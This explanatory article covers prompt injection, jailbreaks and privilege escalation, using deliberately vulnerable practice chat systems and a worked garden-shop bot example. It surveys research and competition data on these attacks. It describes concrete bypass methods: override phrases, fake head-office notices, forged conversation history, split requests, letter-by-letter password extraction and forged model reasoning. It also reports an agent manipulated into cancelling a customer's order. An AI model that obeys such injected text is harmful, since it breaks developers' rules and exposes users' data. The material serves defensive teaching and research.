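# Direct prompt injection, role-play jailbreaks and privilege escalation in deliberately vulnerable chat interfaces

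## What a chat model reads and how attacks on it are named

A deliberately vulnerable chat interface, or practice system, is a chat application built with known flaws so that people can legally attack it and learn from it. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. People who use practice systems try to make the model act against its developer's instructions, or use role play to get it to produce content it normally refuses. Some try to reach data and functions that their account isn't authorized to use. The same weaknesses occur in support bots on ordinary websites, so this practice is useful to the people who have to secure those bots.

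### One sequence of tokens

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text (often a word or part of one) that each have a number in the model's vocabulary. Willison (2025), who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, points out in his running blog series *Prompt injection* that whatever a user or developer writes becomes a list of integers. The context window is the longest list a model can take in at once. A model ordinarily keeps nothing between messages, so the application resends the whole conversation each time.

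A shop that sells garden tools might run a support bot whose developer has written a system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's messages. The prompt tells the model to answer questions about products and deliveries, includes a staff discount code, FERN20, that the model must not reveal, and describes a function that looks up orders. A customer asks about delivery times, receives an answer, and then asks where a parcel is. The application joins the system prompt, the first question, the first answer and the new question, in that order, and sends them to the model as one text. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, illustrates the same arrangement with a financial assistant. A user asks for a company's net income and then for "their" cash flow, and the second question makes sense only because the first is still in the context.

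Real support bots look much like this one. *When AI Meets the Web* (2025), a study of third-party chatbot plugins for websites, reproduces several system prompts from live use. One, with a listed popularity of 36 percent, names the bot "AI Assistant", restricts it to the information supplied, gives it a fixed reply to anything else and forbids it from breaking character. A rarer one, at 4 percent, adds a warning that users may try to trick the bot into unrelated tasks. These rules are plain English sentences, like the garden shop's rule about FERN20. Putting a secret in a system prompt is a mistake, though in a practice system it is deliberate. Aalto University's course text *Attacking LLM Systems* lists secrets in prompts among the ways applications leak data, and describes such leaks as often a fault of system design.

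A chat template determines how messages are joined. *TEMPLATEFUZZ* (2026) lists its parts: the system message, the user and assistant messages, role markers that label the speaker of each segment, and delimiters that separate the segments. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) notes that different model families mark the same role with entirely different special tokens, because each model's training fixed its own. Some templates also lack a role. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) ran conversations on three open models, with a system prompt for Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 but not for Gemma 2, whose template has no place for one.

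A developer's "system prompt" is not always in the system role, even where one exists. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) examines applications that use Handlebars, a tool for filling text templates, to turn a conversation with several roles into a single string, which they send as one user message. The system field holds only a generic sentence about being a helpful assistant. The developer's instructions are in the user message, where they have no more authority than any text an attacker has inserted.

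### How the reply comes about

From the sequence it receives, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The surrounding software picks a token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, until the model produces the token that ends the turn. If x stands for everything in the context and t₁, t₂ and so on for the tokens of the reply, then

P(reply | x) = P(t₁ | x) × P(t₂ | x, t₁) × P(t₃ | x, t₁, t₂) × …

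Each factor depends on the tokens already chosen. Suppose a customer asks the garden shop's bot for the discount code and the model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.95 as the first token. The reply will most likely be a refusal. But it may instead open with "Sure", and after "Sure, the code is" the probability of FERN20 is far higher than it was at the start. One technique in NIST's catalogue uses this effect by asking the model to begin with an affirmative phrase.

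The same message can therefore produce a refusal at one time and the code at another, with no change to the bot. Settings such as temperature, top-k and top-p control how the software picks from the probabilities, which partly determines how often each result occurs. An attack on a chat model thus has a probability of success, and NIST notes that attackers differ in how much they can influence the generation, for example by changing the temperature.

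### Markers without a lock

Role markers are supposed to tell the model how to treat each segment. According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), the user marker is meant for outside text that may be hostile and needs a response, the assistant marker for the model's own earlier output, and the tool marker for outside content that the model should use but never obey. Model makers also train their models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the developer above the user and the user above retrieved text.

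A marker is a token like any other, and it changes the reply only as far as the model has learned in training to let it. By contrast, if a shop's website passes a customer's search term to the database as a parameter, the database engine receives the query and the term separately and cannot execute the term as a command. An account without the right to read the salary table gets an error message however the request is worded. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no counterpart to these protections. Because inside the model there is "only ever 'next token'", prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection, the corresponding attack on databases.

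His argument is about guarantees. A well-trained model can still follow the developer over the user nearly all the time, and in the garden shop the sentence about FERN20 makes a reply containing the code less likely but not impossible. Ye and colleagues found that models often identify whose text a passage is by its style rather than its marker.

Refusals are also learned tendencies. After its initial training on text, a model continues a dangerous request as readily as a harmless one. Its developer then trains it further on example conversations and on people's ratings of replies, which makes the kind of reply people prefer more likely. For dangerous requests, people prefer a refusal, so the model develops a strong tendency to open with one when a request resembles those in the training. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that relatively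 light further training can weaken or remove refusals in models whose weights anyone can download. Companies often also put filters around a model, but these are other programs that an attacker has to deal with separately.

### Whose rule the attack breaks

The developer wrote the system prompt for the garden shop's bot, and the model maker trained its refusals. The clearest way to tell the attacks apart is by whose rules the attacker wants to break. *Position* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the security of AI agents, makes the same distinction. It describes a direct prompt injection as a request that conflicts with constraints from the system or the developer, and a jailbreak as a request for something the system is not allowed to provide in any context. In both cases the person typing is a legitimate user, whereas in indirect prompt injection the command comes from a source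 with no authority to give one.

Applied to the shop, the names fall out as follows.

| What happens | Name | Whose rule it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| A customer writes that the earlier instructions no longer apply, and the bot composes a pirate poem | Direct prompt injection | The developer's |
| A customer gets the bot to repeat its instructions, FERN20 included | Prompt leaking, by direct prompt injection | The developer's |
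| A supplier hides a sentence in a product page; the bot retrieves the page and praises only that supplier's spades | Indirect prompt injection | The developer's, with no wrongdoing by the customer |
| A customer has the bot play a character in a story and obtains dangerous instructions that it otherwise refuses | Jailbreak, here a role-play jailbreak | The model maker's |
| A customer has the bot look up a stranger's order, and the order function returns it | Privilege escalation | The shop's rules on who may see what |

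Some of these names describe a means and others a result, so one incident can have two names. Prompt leaking, which NIST lists as prompt extraction, is a result that attackers usually achieve by injection. Privilege escalation means that a user gains access or powers they were not granted. OWASP's *LLM01*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, gives a scenario similar to the garden shop example. An attacker tells a support chatbot to forget its instructions and query private data stores, which leads to privilege escalation. David C uses an old term for this, the confused deputy, meaning a component with high privileges that someone with lower privileges induces to act on their behalf. The amount of damage depends on the software around the model. Aalto University observes that a tool that only searches documentation is much safer than one that can send messages or delete records.

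Other authors draw the line between injection and jailbreaking differently. An older wording of the same OWASP text treats direct injection and jailbreaking as one thing. NIST calls any attack by the main user a direct prompting attack. Within that category, injection means adding instructions to more trusted ones, and a jailbreak is an attempt to get round restrictions on the model's output. Willison calls an attack injection only if the application joins trusted and untrusted text in its prompt, and he defines jailbreaking as an attack on safety filters within the model itself. In *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, Willison (2025) blames the confusion on the name, because people who had never heard of SQL injection guessed that the term meant injecting a bad prompt into a chatbot. Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* revises the definitions its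 author gave in an earlier paper on HackAPrompt, a prompt-attack competition. It ties injection to the developer's instructions and jailbreaking to the model's safety mechanisms.

The dispute has practical consequences. Willison warns that a detector trained on jailbreaks may block a sentimental story written to extract a napalm recipe but pass a request to forward the latest sales figures, because the second request doesn't look dangerous. Classifying attacks by objective handles such cases well. No model maker trains a model to refuse to reveal garden-shop discounts, so extracting FERN20 is an injection even if the attacker uses role play. A request for dangerous instructions is a jailbreak even if it opens by telling the model to ignore the system prompt. A practice system with a planted password therefore tests how well a developer's instruction holds, but gives little evidence of how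 well the model's refusals would hold. The two categories overlap when a system prompt repeats the model maker's prohibitions, as many do, because a single reply can then break both parties' rules.

### What counts as a success

Because the outcome varies from one try to the next, researchers report an attack success rate. A judge, which can be a person, a fixed rule or another model, decides whether each response counts as a success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, stress that the rate, despite its name, is a share of attack goals and not of attacks. For the garden shop, a tester might set four goals: the discount code, the full system prompt, a stranger's order and the pirate poem. If the tester samples one response for each goal and the judge accepts one of the four, the one-shot success rate is 25 percent. If the tester samples twenty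 responses for each goal and the judge accepts at least one response for three of the goals, the best-of-20 success rate is 75 percent. In general, the best-of-K success rate, which Chouldechova and colleagues call Top-1 of K, is the share of goals that at least one of K responses reaches.

The two rates can differ greatly. If each response to a given prompt independently has the same chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K responses is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1 percent and K at 392, that chance is 98 percent. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because of an earlier study whose method varied the sampling settings. That study reported a success rate of 0.89 for its own method on Llama 2, an open model from 2023, against 0.31 for a rival. It used the most promising of 392 responses per goal for its own method but only one response for the rival, so the comparison could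 not show which method was better.

Judges make mistakes too. A rule that searches the bot's replies for the string FERN20 misses a reply that spells the code backwards, and it wrongly counts a refusal that happens to repeat the customer's own correct guess. If the true success rate is α, the judge recognises a share TPR of the real successes and wrongly accepts a share FPR of the failures, then the expected measured rate is

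TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each fail on exactly half of the attacks, and a judge is right 80 percent of the time on each. The measured attack success rates are 60 percent for one system and 46 percent for the other. The judge would produce the higher rate if it caught 90 percent of the successful attacks on the first system and wrongly counted 30 percent of the failed attacks as successes. It would produce the lower rate if those figures were 76 and 16 percent on the second system. Two equally vulnerable systems can therefore look quite different if the judge errs in different directions on their replies.

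## How deliberately vulnerable chat interfaces are built

A designer can avoid most of these judging errors by giving players a goal that a simple program can check. Many practice systems therefore contain a secret word, which players type into a box to prove that an attack worked. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) collected attacks this way from players of Gandalf, a web game in which a chat model guards a password. An attack counted if the player got the password, so nobody had to guess the player's intent.

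The garden shop's bot already has such a secret, FERN20, in its system prompt. To turn the bot into a practice system, a designer would copy it, replace the customers and orders with invented ones, and invite people to attack the copy. The invitation is essential because people should test only systems that they own or whose owner has agreed to the test. Trying the same attacks on a shop's live bot without permission can be a crime in many countries, even if the attacker only wanted to learn. Pfister and colleagues put this rule into their dataset's licence, which forbids offensive security work without the system owner's prior consent.

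### What each planted flaw teaches

At Gandalf's first level, the system prompt contains the password and no instruction to hide it, so a player only has to ask. This shows learners that anything in the context window can end up in a reply. TryHackMe's *LLM Security*, an online lesson with its own practice assistant, advises assuming that attackers can extract a system prompt.

The next flaw is a weak system prompt, which protects the password only by telling the model not to reveal it. In a walkthrough by Lakera, the security company that runs Gandalf, the model now refuses when asked directly for the password. But when a player asks whether the password is "glue", the model says it isn't and gives the right word. The wrong guess presumably didn't look enough like a request for the password.

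An over-powered tool is a function that can do more than the bot's job requires. The model names the function in its reply, and the surrounding software runs it. PortSwigger's *Web LLM attacks*, a free training page from a company that makes web security software, uses the term "excessive agency" for cases where a model has access to sensitive functions and users can get it to use them unsafely. In PortSwigger's exercises, a web shop's chat model can delete customers' accounts or run any database command. PortSwigger advises treating every function the model can call as open to the public, and having the application check permissions itself. If the garden shop's order function returned only the logged-in customer's orders, no prompt could make it return another customer's.

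Unchecked output is a flaw in the web page that displays the model's reply. If the page inserts the reply without making any code in it harmless, the reader's browser runs that code, an attack known as cross-site scripting. In one PortSwigger lab, a shop's review page displays code as plain text, but its chat window runs it. The learner puts code in a product review. The model detects and ignores a crude version, but it repeats a better disguised one word for word. When the next customer asks about the product, the code runs in their browser and they lose their account. The developer could fix this by making the chat window display code as plain text, without changing the model.

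Some designers also add filters, with gaps for learners to find, that check the user's message before the model reads it or the reply before the user sees it. A few practice systems have controls for temperature, top-k and top-p. Learners who run a model on their own computer with tools like Ollama or llama.cpp can usually set all three, whereas public games tend to have fixed settings. By using the controls, learners see that a test result is incomplete without the settings that produced it.

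Exercises often label their flaws with numbers from OWASP's list of risks, and the numbers change between editions. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the 2026 edition puts prompt injection first, excessive agency third, "hidden context exposure" eighth and improper output handling tenth. A practice lab updated in October 2026 still lists excessive agency sixth.

### Weak models and weak applications

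A learner can tell how much of a practice system's weakness lies in its model by asking whether a stronger model would remove it. In OWASP's *Basileak*, a stronger model would remove nearly all of it. Its developers took Falcon 7B, a small open model from 2023, and trained it further to give in to twelve kinds of attack, including false claims of authority, urgency, role play and requests to summarise the secret. The game has six stages. The first shows the model's ordinary refusal, and later ones cover techniques such as fake debug modes and extracting a secret piece by piece. The model repeats a fixed refusal up to three times before it complies, which shows learners that a scripted refusal doesn't stop a persistent attacker. OWASP reports a score of 74.5 out of 100 for the current version, where a higher score means the planted weaknesses work more reliably.

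In PortSwigger's shop, by contrast, the model is good enough to flag suspicious reviews, and the serious flaws are in the code around it. A stronger model might catch the disguised review more often, but the chat window would still run any code that got through. A newer PortSwigger exercise increases the possible damage by giving an AI scanner a user's login details and having it read blog posts that other people can write.

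In Gandalf, Lakera barely changes the model and builds the levels mainly from checks around it. At level 3, a program blocks any reply that contains the password, so players ask for the word letter by letter or in pig Latin. At level 4, a second model checks each message and reply for leaks, but only one exchange at a time, so players can ask for the first half of the password and then the second. Level 5 rejects messages containing "password" or "secret", so players can ask in German instead. Level 6 uses a model to check messages, and Lakera's staff were surprised at how easily people got past it with indirect questions, such as a request for songs with the word in their titles. Level 7 combines the checks from levels 3, 4 and 6, but a request for an acrostic poem about the secret still got through. About three weeks after the launch in May 2023, 8 percent of users had got past level 7.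 By Lakera's later count, almost 17 percent of more than a million players had reached the final level, though players may have shared solutions in the meantime.

HackerDNA's *Prompt Injection* lab combines all of these. Its support assistant, Qwenly, runs on a small local model and has a secret in its system prompt, filters on its input and output, and a tool that can read files outside its intended folder.

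| System | Model | Main planted flaws | With a stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basileak | Falcon 7B, trained to give in | The model's own tendencies | The exercise would largely stop working |
| Gandalf | Ordinary commercial model | Password in the prompt, filters with gaps | Harder, with the password still in the context |
| Qwenly | Small local model | Secret in the prompt, filters with gaps, file tool with too much reach | Harder to persuade, with the tool still able to read the files |
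| PortSwigger's shop | Ordinary live model | Over-powered functions, unchecked output | Harder to trick, with the same functions and chat window |

Most of these systems stop once the attack has worked, but in GitHub's *A free hands-on course on AI security*, players must then secure the application they attacked, so they also learn which part of the code needs to change. Lakera has also moved away from single passwords with its newer game, Agent Breaker, which has ten applications to attack.

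### What public games have recorded

Because games attract many players and log what they type, they have produced some of the largest collections of human-written attacks.

| Game | Collected or published | Players | Attempts | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt, practice page | 2023 | Over 2,800 in the whole contest | 560,161 | 7.7% |
| Tensor Trust, attacks on others | June 2023 to February 2024 | 3,244 | 415,644 | 7.9% |
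| Gandalf, research version | October to November 2024 | 15,448 | 279,675 | Counted by player instead |
| AI Agent Red Teaming Challenge | 2025 | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million | About 3% |
| Indirect injection competition | 2026 | 464 | 271,588 chats | About 3% |

The percentages are shares of all attempts, including careless and half-finished ones, so they are much lower than the share of goals that players eventually reached. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto et al., 2023) describes ten challenges set on three models that are now outdated: GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and FLAN-T5. In most challenges, the player had to make the model output a fixed phrase. Players solved nine within a few days, but nobody solved the tenth, which accepted only emojis.

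Some of the winning methods depended on the scoring rules. GPT-3.5 often produced the target phrase and then kept writing, which counted as a failure. One team therefore padded its message with thousands of tokens, so that the context window had room for only a very short reply. An attacker who wanted the garden shop's discount code would have no reason to do this, since extra text after the code wouldn't matter.

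*Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) describes a game with a similarly strict judge. Each player protects a pretend bank account with an opening instruction, an access code and a closing instruction. The game puts the attacker's text between the two instructions, and the attacker wins if the model replies "access granted" and nothing more. In October 2026, Chen, Zheng and Zhu analysed the full log in *What Victims Take Away*. They had an assistant read 104 replies that began with "access granted" but continued, all of which the game had counted as failures. The assistant judged that 98 percent of them granted access at least partly.

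Toyer and colleagues grouped 3,912 successful attacks by strategy, though they call the counts very rough. The largest groups were plain requests or orders, long runs of repeated characters, and requests to begin the reply with a given phrase. Popular strategies changed quickly. Early players mostly just asked, then many had the model play a "sentient door" with a new access code, and later they exploited a quirk of one 2023 model, GPT-3.5, which handled a rare token badly.

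Attacks spread partly because each player could read every attack against their own account. Chen and colleagues found that within a week players reused 10.0 percent of the attacks that had beaten them, but only 0.03 percent of comparable circulating attacks that had never reached them. Attackers had first received the text from someone else in 23.2 percent of the successful attacks that got the model to grant access directly. The log's hundreds of thousands of attacks are therefore far from independent, and a model trained to resist the popular ones may have learned only a few patterns.

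Victims also repaired their defences, mostly by rewriting the instructions, which made similar attacks less successful but did not stop them. After the change, attacks that closely resembled the one that had broken in succeeded against the victim 22 percent of the time, down from 52 percent. Their success rate against other players stayed at about 25 percent. In a stricter comparison of 203 break-ins, the rate against victims fell by 24.5 percentage points more than the rate against other players.

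The Gandalf data give a better comparison of defences, because Pfister and colleagues randomly assigned each player a defence and one of three OpenAI models. The defences were a longer system prompt, a search for forbidden strings, and a second model used as a checker. When the researchers ran the last prompt of each session against all three defences, only 14.5 percent of the attacks failed against every one, so each defence caught attacks that another missed. Between 2.9 and 6.4 percent of the players who faced all three together got through, depending on the bot's task. The researchers also calculated that ending a session after three flagged messages would have stopped 75 percent of the attacks that had slipped past all the separate defences, but would also have locked out some legitimate users whose questions looked suspicious. A narrower task also made the bot harder to beat. With GPT-4o-mini,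 players solved an average of 1.50 levels against a general assistant and 1.01 against one that only summarised text.

More recent competitions use models that act through tools. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), players got each of the 22 models to break every kind of rule the contest targeted. For breaches of confidentiality, 7.8 percent of direct attacks and 29.8 percent of indirect attacks succeeded. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports 8,648 successful attacks on 13 models, including the Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 families. The low success rates in these contests cannot show that models have become safer than those of 2023, because the goals, players and judges all differ.

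### Why a solution can fail on the second try

PortSwigger warns learners that its labs use a live model and that it cannot guarantee how the chat will respond, although its staff have tested the solutions extensively. Learners may have to rephrase a prompt or, in the scanner exercise, repeat the scan.

A published solution can fail mainly because the model samples each reply anew. If a solution works 60 percent of the time, and each try is independent, then 16 percent of learners will see it fail twice in a row. The first attempt and the model's refusal also stay in the context for the second, so a learner who wants to repeat an attack exactly needs to start a new chat. The company that hosts the model may also have updated it since the solution was written. Schulhoff and colleagues warn of this problem with their own data, in which they had already found at least 6,000 prompts that work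 only some of the time.

Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't entirely remove the variation between tries. Toyer and colleagues did so in Tensor Trust, yet players who had stolen the right access code sometimes had to enter it several times before the model accepted it. Testers therefore need only one success to show that an attack is possible, but they can't rule it out after one failure, so a useful test report gives the number of tries.

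### From practice system to product

The model is the most obvious difference between a practice system and a product. Many exercises use small or outdated models, and nearly all of the older data comes from such models. A newer model may resist a trick that worked on GPT-3.5, but it may also follow a complicated or encoded request that a small model would fail to interpret. Testers therefore have to retry an attack on the model the product uses.

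Toyer and colleagues ran such a test in 2023. They took three attacks from the game that had shown some promise elsewhere, adapted them to ask for a joke that ChatGPT, Claude and Bard normally refused to tell, and tried ten phrasings of the request. One attack worked reliably on all three chatbots. The other two did no better than a dummy attack made of irrelevant text. The researchers also tried prompt injection on other applications and could usually override the system prompts with little effort. Those applications were easier to attack than the game, where the defenders were expecting attacks.

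Gandalf's players also know that there is a password to find, and the game confirms it when they find it. Someone who coaxes a discount code out of a real shop's bot cannot tell from the reply whether the code is real, because models can make up plausible codes. A well-built product has no secret in its prompt. Pfister and colleagues accept that password extraction is a narrow task and that conclusions about other applications need other evidence.

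Practice systems also tend to leave out monitoring. Gandalf's players can send unlimited messages, so an attack that works once in fifty tries will eventually succeed. A shop that counts suspicious messages and suspends the account after the third would stop most people long before that.

Flaws in the surrounding code transfer more directly. If a product's chat window runs code from the model's replies, or its order function never checks who is asking, the product has that flaw whichever model the company uses, and a developer can find it by reading the code. To learn how often an attack would reach such a flaw, the garden shop's developer would have to attack a private copy of the shop's bot with the same model, prompt, functions and limits.

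## How direct prompt injection overrides the developer's instructions

Suppose a customer tells the garden shop's bot that the instructions above were for last week's sale and no longer apply, then tells it to write a short poem about pirates. The application adds this message to the context, but nothing deletes or disables the developer's instructions, which are still there word for word when the model computes the first token of its reply.

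The message asks for a pirate poem, which conflicts only with the developer's sentence limiting the bot to products and deliveries. The request doesn't affect the rule about FERN20, so a bot that writes the poem may still refuse to give out the code. The remark about last week's sale is meant to make the limit look out of date, and the model has no record outside the context that would show the remark to be false.

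Training in the instruction hierarchy makes the model more likely to open with "Sorry, I can only help with", while training on ordinary conversations, where a good reply does what the latest message asks, makes it more likely to open with a line of verse. If the software picks the verse, the model will usually write the rest of the poem. The model may also produce a compromise, such as a poem about a pirate who buys a spade, in which case the judge needs a rule for deciding whether the attack worked. Once the bot has written one poem, it may be easier to lead off its subject again, because the poem stays in the context.

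*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) describes the attack in terms of two tasks, an original task set by the developer and an injected task added by the attacker. The attack succeeds if the model completes the injected task instead of the original one. Either task can be anything, so an injection need not contain any suspicious words.

Perez and Ribeiro (2022) described the two classic injected tasks, prompt leaking and goal hijacking. In goal hijacking, the user replaces the developer's task with another, as with the pirate poem. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, credit the pair with the first systematic study of the subject. They report that Perez and Ribeiro found that a model trained to follow instructions is inherently open to conflicting ones, and that no training method known in 2022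 could remove this weakness without making the model worse at following legitimate instructions.

### Forms an injection can take

The pirate message is an explicit override, which tells the model to disregard what came before. Ahmed and colleagues attribute its effect to a tendency to follow the most recent command. The attacker doesn't need to know what the system prompt contains. The stock phrases have circulated since 2022, so a developer who tests a bot only with them learns little about how it handles a new one.

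An attacker can also imitate system or template text. For example, the customer's message might include a fake notice from the shop's head office saying that the staff code is now public, or characters that resemble role markers. A careful application converts everything a customer types into ordinary text tokens, so a typed marker never becomes a real one. The imitation can still work if the model has learned to react to text that merely looks official.

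Because the model has no memory of earlier turns, a customer can fake one. The customer pastes in an invented conversation in which the bot has already read out FERN20 to somebody else, then asks it to do the same. Some web pages make this easier by keeping the conversation in the customer's browser and sending it back with each message. The customer can then edit the bot's real replies, leaving the genuine markers around them. The shop can prevent this editing by keeping its own copy of the conversation on the server.

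Splitting a request means dividing it into parts that look harmless and having the model put them together. A customer might tell the bot that A stands for the staff offer and B stands for writing something out in full, then ask it to do B to A. Gandalf's players did something similar over several messages when they asked for one half of the password and then the other.

Any of these forms can be used to extract the system prompt, and some other forms are specific to extraction. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) separates explicit attempts, which ask for the full prompt, from implicit ones. An implicit attempt may ask the model to complete a template that begins like a system prompt, keep repeating a text, or quote the rule behind a refusal. For example, a customer makes an implicit attempt by asking the shop's bot which instruction stops it from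 discussing discounts. Attackers also use role play to override a developer's instructions, and one message often mixes several forms.

### How five families compared in customer service

*Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, December 2025) tested five families of direct injection on bots much like the garden shop's. The benchmark has 100 attack messages covering ten kinds of customer service, each designed to get a concession that the company's policy doesn't allow. Five models replied once to each message, without tools. Two of those models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, then graded every reply from 0 to 5, and a grade of 4 or 5 counted as a success.

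| Family | What the message does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Payload splitting | Divides the request into innocent-looking parts for the model to combine | 26.2% |
| Adversarial suffix | Ends with pressure or constraints meant to force compliance | 19.3% |
| Role play | Gives the bot a character with different duties | 12.3% |
| Obfuscation | Hides the request in an encoding, a roundabout wording or odd formatting | 12.3% |
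| Instruction manipulation | Orders the bot to ignore or override its instructions | 10.2% |

Zhang adjusted these rates for differences between services, models and judges. The label for the last row is uncertain because Zhang calls the fifth family instruction manipulation when describing the method and prompt leakage when giving the result. If "instruction manipulation" is right, the best-known form of injection was the least effective. The two judges ranked the families in the same order, so the ranking is less likely to reflect one judge's bias. They could still share a bias, and Zhang recommends checking such grades against a sample graded by people.

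Success rates varied more by type of service than by type of attack. Attacks succeeded about 56 percent of the time on the airline bot and 28 percent on the hotel front desk bot, compared with 2 to 6 percent on the housing, healthcare and second-hand marketplace bots. Each service had only about ten attack messages, so its rate depends a good deal on which ones Zhang wrote. But the spread is wide enough to suggest that developers should test their own bot and its rules before relying on an average for the model.

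DeepSeek v3.2 had the highest adjusted rate, 26.5 percent, followed by GPT-5 with 22.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro with 14.0, GPT-4o with 8.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 with 6.5. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures are out of date. GPT-5 came out more than a year after GPT-4o but had a higher rate, which shows that a newer model can be easier to attack than an older one. Zhang scored only the first reply, so the results leave out attacks built up over several messages and cases where a bot agrees at first but later refuses or calls in a member of staff.

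### How a model infers who is speaking

When a customer types a fake notice from head office, it arrives inside the markers for a user's message. If the model relied on those markers, the notice would have no more authority than anything else the customer typed. Ye and colleagues argue that models rely largely on style, so text that sounds like a trusted role gains that role's authority. They call this role confusion.

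To measure it, they built probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal state at each token. They took web text that had nothing to do with chat and wrapped each passage in the markers for five roles in turn: system, user, assistant, tool and the model's own reasoning. (Many recent models write out a chain of thought, a stretch of intermediate reasoning, before they answer.) The words were identical in all five versions, so a probe could learn to tell them apart only by the trace that the markers leave inside the model. If h is the internal state at a given token, the probe's output for reasoning is

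P(reasoning | h),

the probability that the model represents this token as part of its own reasoning. The other four roles have corresponding scores.

Ye and colleagues tried the probes on a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. With the correct markers, the tokens of the model's reasoning scored 85 percent as reasoning on average, while the user's tokens scored 3 percent and the assistant's 5 percent. When they removed every marker, the reasoning still scored 83 percent. When they put the entire conversation inside user markers, the passages written in the style of reasoning scored 85 percent as reasoning and 2 percent as user text. The probes had been trained to detect only the effect of the markers, yet style alone produced the same effect and outweighed the markers when the two conflicted. Across four open models and 200 real conversations,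 text in a user's style kept a user score of 76 to 88 percent even inside the markers for tool output.

The researchers also turned the effect into an attack. They had a second model write false reasoning in the target model's style, concluding that a forbidden request was acceptable, and added this reasoning to the request. The attack's goal makes it a jailbreak, but it works by imitating a trusted role. They tested it with 313 harmful requests on six OpenAI models. Plain requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded 0 to 4 percent of the time. With the false reasoning, the rate was above 80 percent for the two gpt-oss models and o4-mini, and between 17 and 52 percent for the three GPT-5 models.

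The style of the reasoning mattered far more than its content. Absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked 60 percent of the time and plausible ones 63 percent. But when another model reworded the same arguments so that they no longer resembled the target's reasoning, the success rate fell from 61 to 10 percent.

The probe scores followed the same pattern as these results. The false reasoning averaged 79 percent on the reasoning score, compared with 68 percent for the models' genuine reasoning and 29 percent for the reworded versions. When Ye and colleagues grouped all 626 attempts by score, 9 percent of attacks succeeded in the lowest group and 90 percent in the highest. The probe scores the attacker's text as the model processes it, so the score is available before the model begins its reply.

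Half of those 626 attempts were reworded versions of the other half, so the trend partly reflects the difference between the two sets, and the rewording may have removed something persuasive besides the style. To avoid this problem, a second experiment hid one fixed command, to send a secret file to an outside server, in web pages that an agent had to summarise. The researchers changed only the text around the command, using 212 framings, some of which just said that the next words came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, success rose from 2 percent in the group with the lowest user scores to 70 percent in the group with the highest. Higher scores went with more success even among the framings that attributed the command to the user, which is good evidence that the score captures something beyond the wording of that claim.

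The probes covered four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Ye and colleagues attacked the GPT-5 models but did not probe them, so the internal explanation is an extrapolation for the largest systems. The researchers also found that the later text appears in the context, the lower it scores as system text, and that inserting extra system markers doesn't help. This fits earlier findings that system prompts become less effective as they grow longer, so the garden shop's developer would do well to keep the prompt short.

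### Training a model to rank instructions

Model makers try to prevent these failures through instruction-hierarchy training. They show the model conversations in which a lower-ranked message contradicts a higher-ranked one, and reward replies that follow the higher-ranked message. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, list several reasons why this is hard. A model may break a developer's rule because it is unable to follow it, rather than because it ranked the messages wrongly. Some conflicts are ambiguous. A model can also earn rewards by refusing nearly every request, which would make the garden shop's bot safe but useless.

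Guo and colleagues designed training tasks with these problems in mind and trained GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, on them while an automated attacker kept producing new examples. The model's average score on 16 robustness tests rose from 84.1 to 94.1 percent, and its unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6 to 0.7 percent.

The gains were uneven. OpenAI ranks its own system messages above those of the developers who build on its models, and its internal tests score each pair of ranks separately. The score rose from 0.83 to 0.95 for conflicts between developer and user and from 0.84 to 0.95 for system against user, but stayed at 0.86 for system against developer. The garden shop depends on the model following the developer over the user, and a score of 0.95 still leaves some failures. The training also lowered the model's win rate against replies from an older model, o1, from 0.71 to 0.66, although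 its scores in science and mathematics held steady. The trade-off that Perez and Ribeiro described in 2022 is now much smaller but still exists.

The training examples don't have to resemble real conversations. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) trains models to treat the higher instruction as a function and the lower one as its input. For instance, the developer might tell the model to count the words in whatever the user sends, and the user might send an order to write a poem. The correct reply is the word count, which a simple program can check. Training on these artificial conflicts significantly improved how well models followed the hierarchy in realistic use.

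OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model trained to find prompt injections by playing against other models. The attacker earns a reward when an injection works, and the defenders earn one when they resist it and still finish their original task. In a copy of a public competition on indirect injection, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of scenarios, compared with 13 percent for human attackers. It also successfully attacked an AI agent running a working vending machine in OpenAI's office, cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

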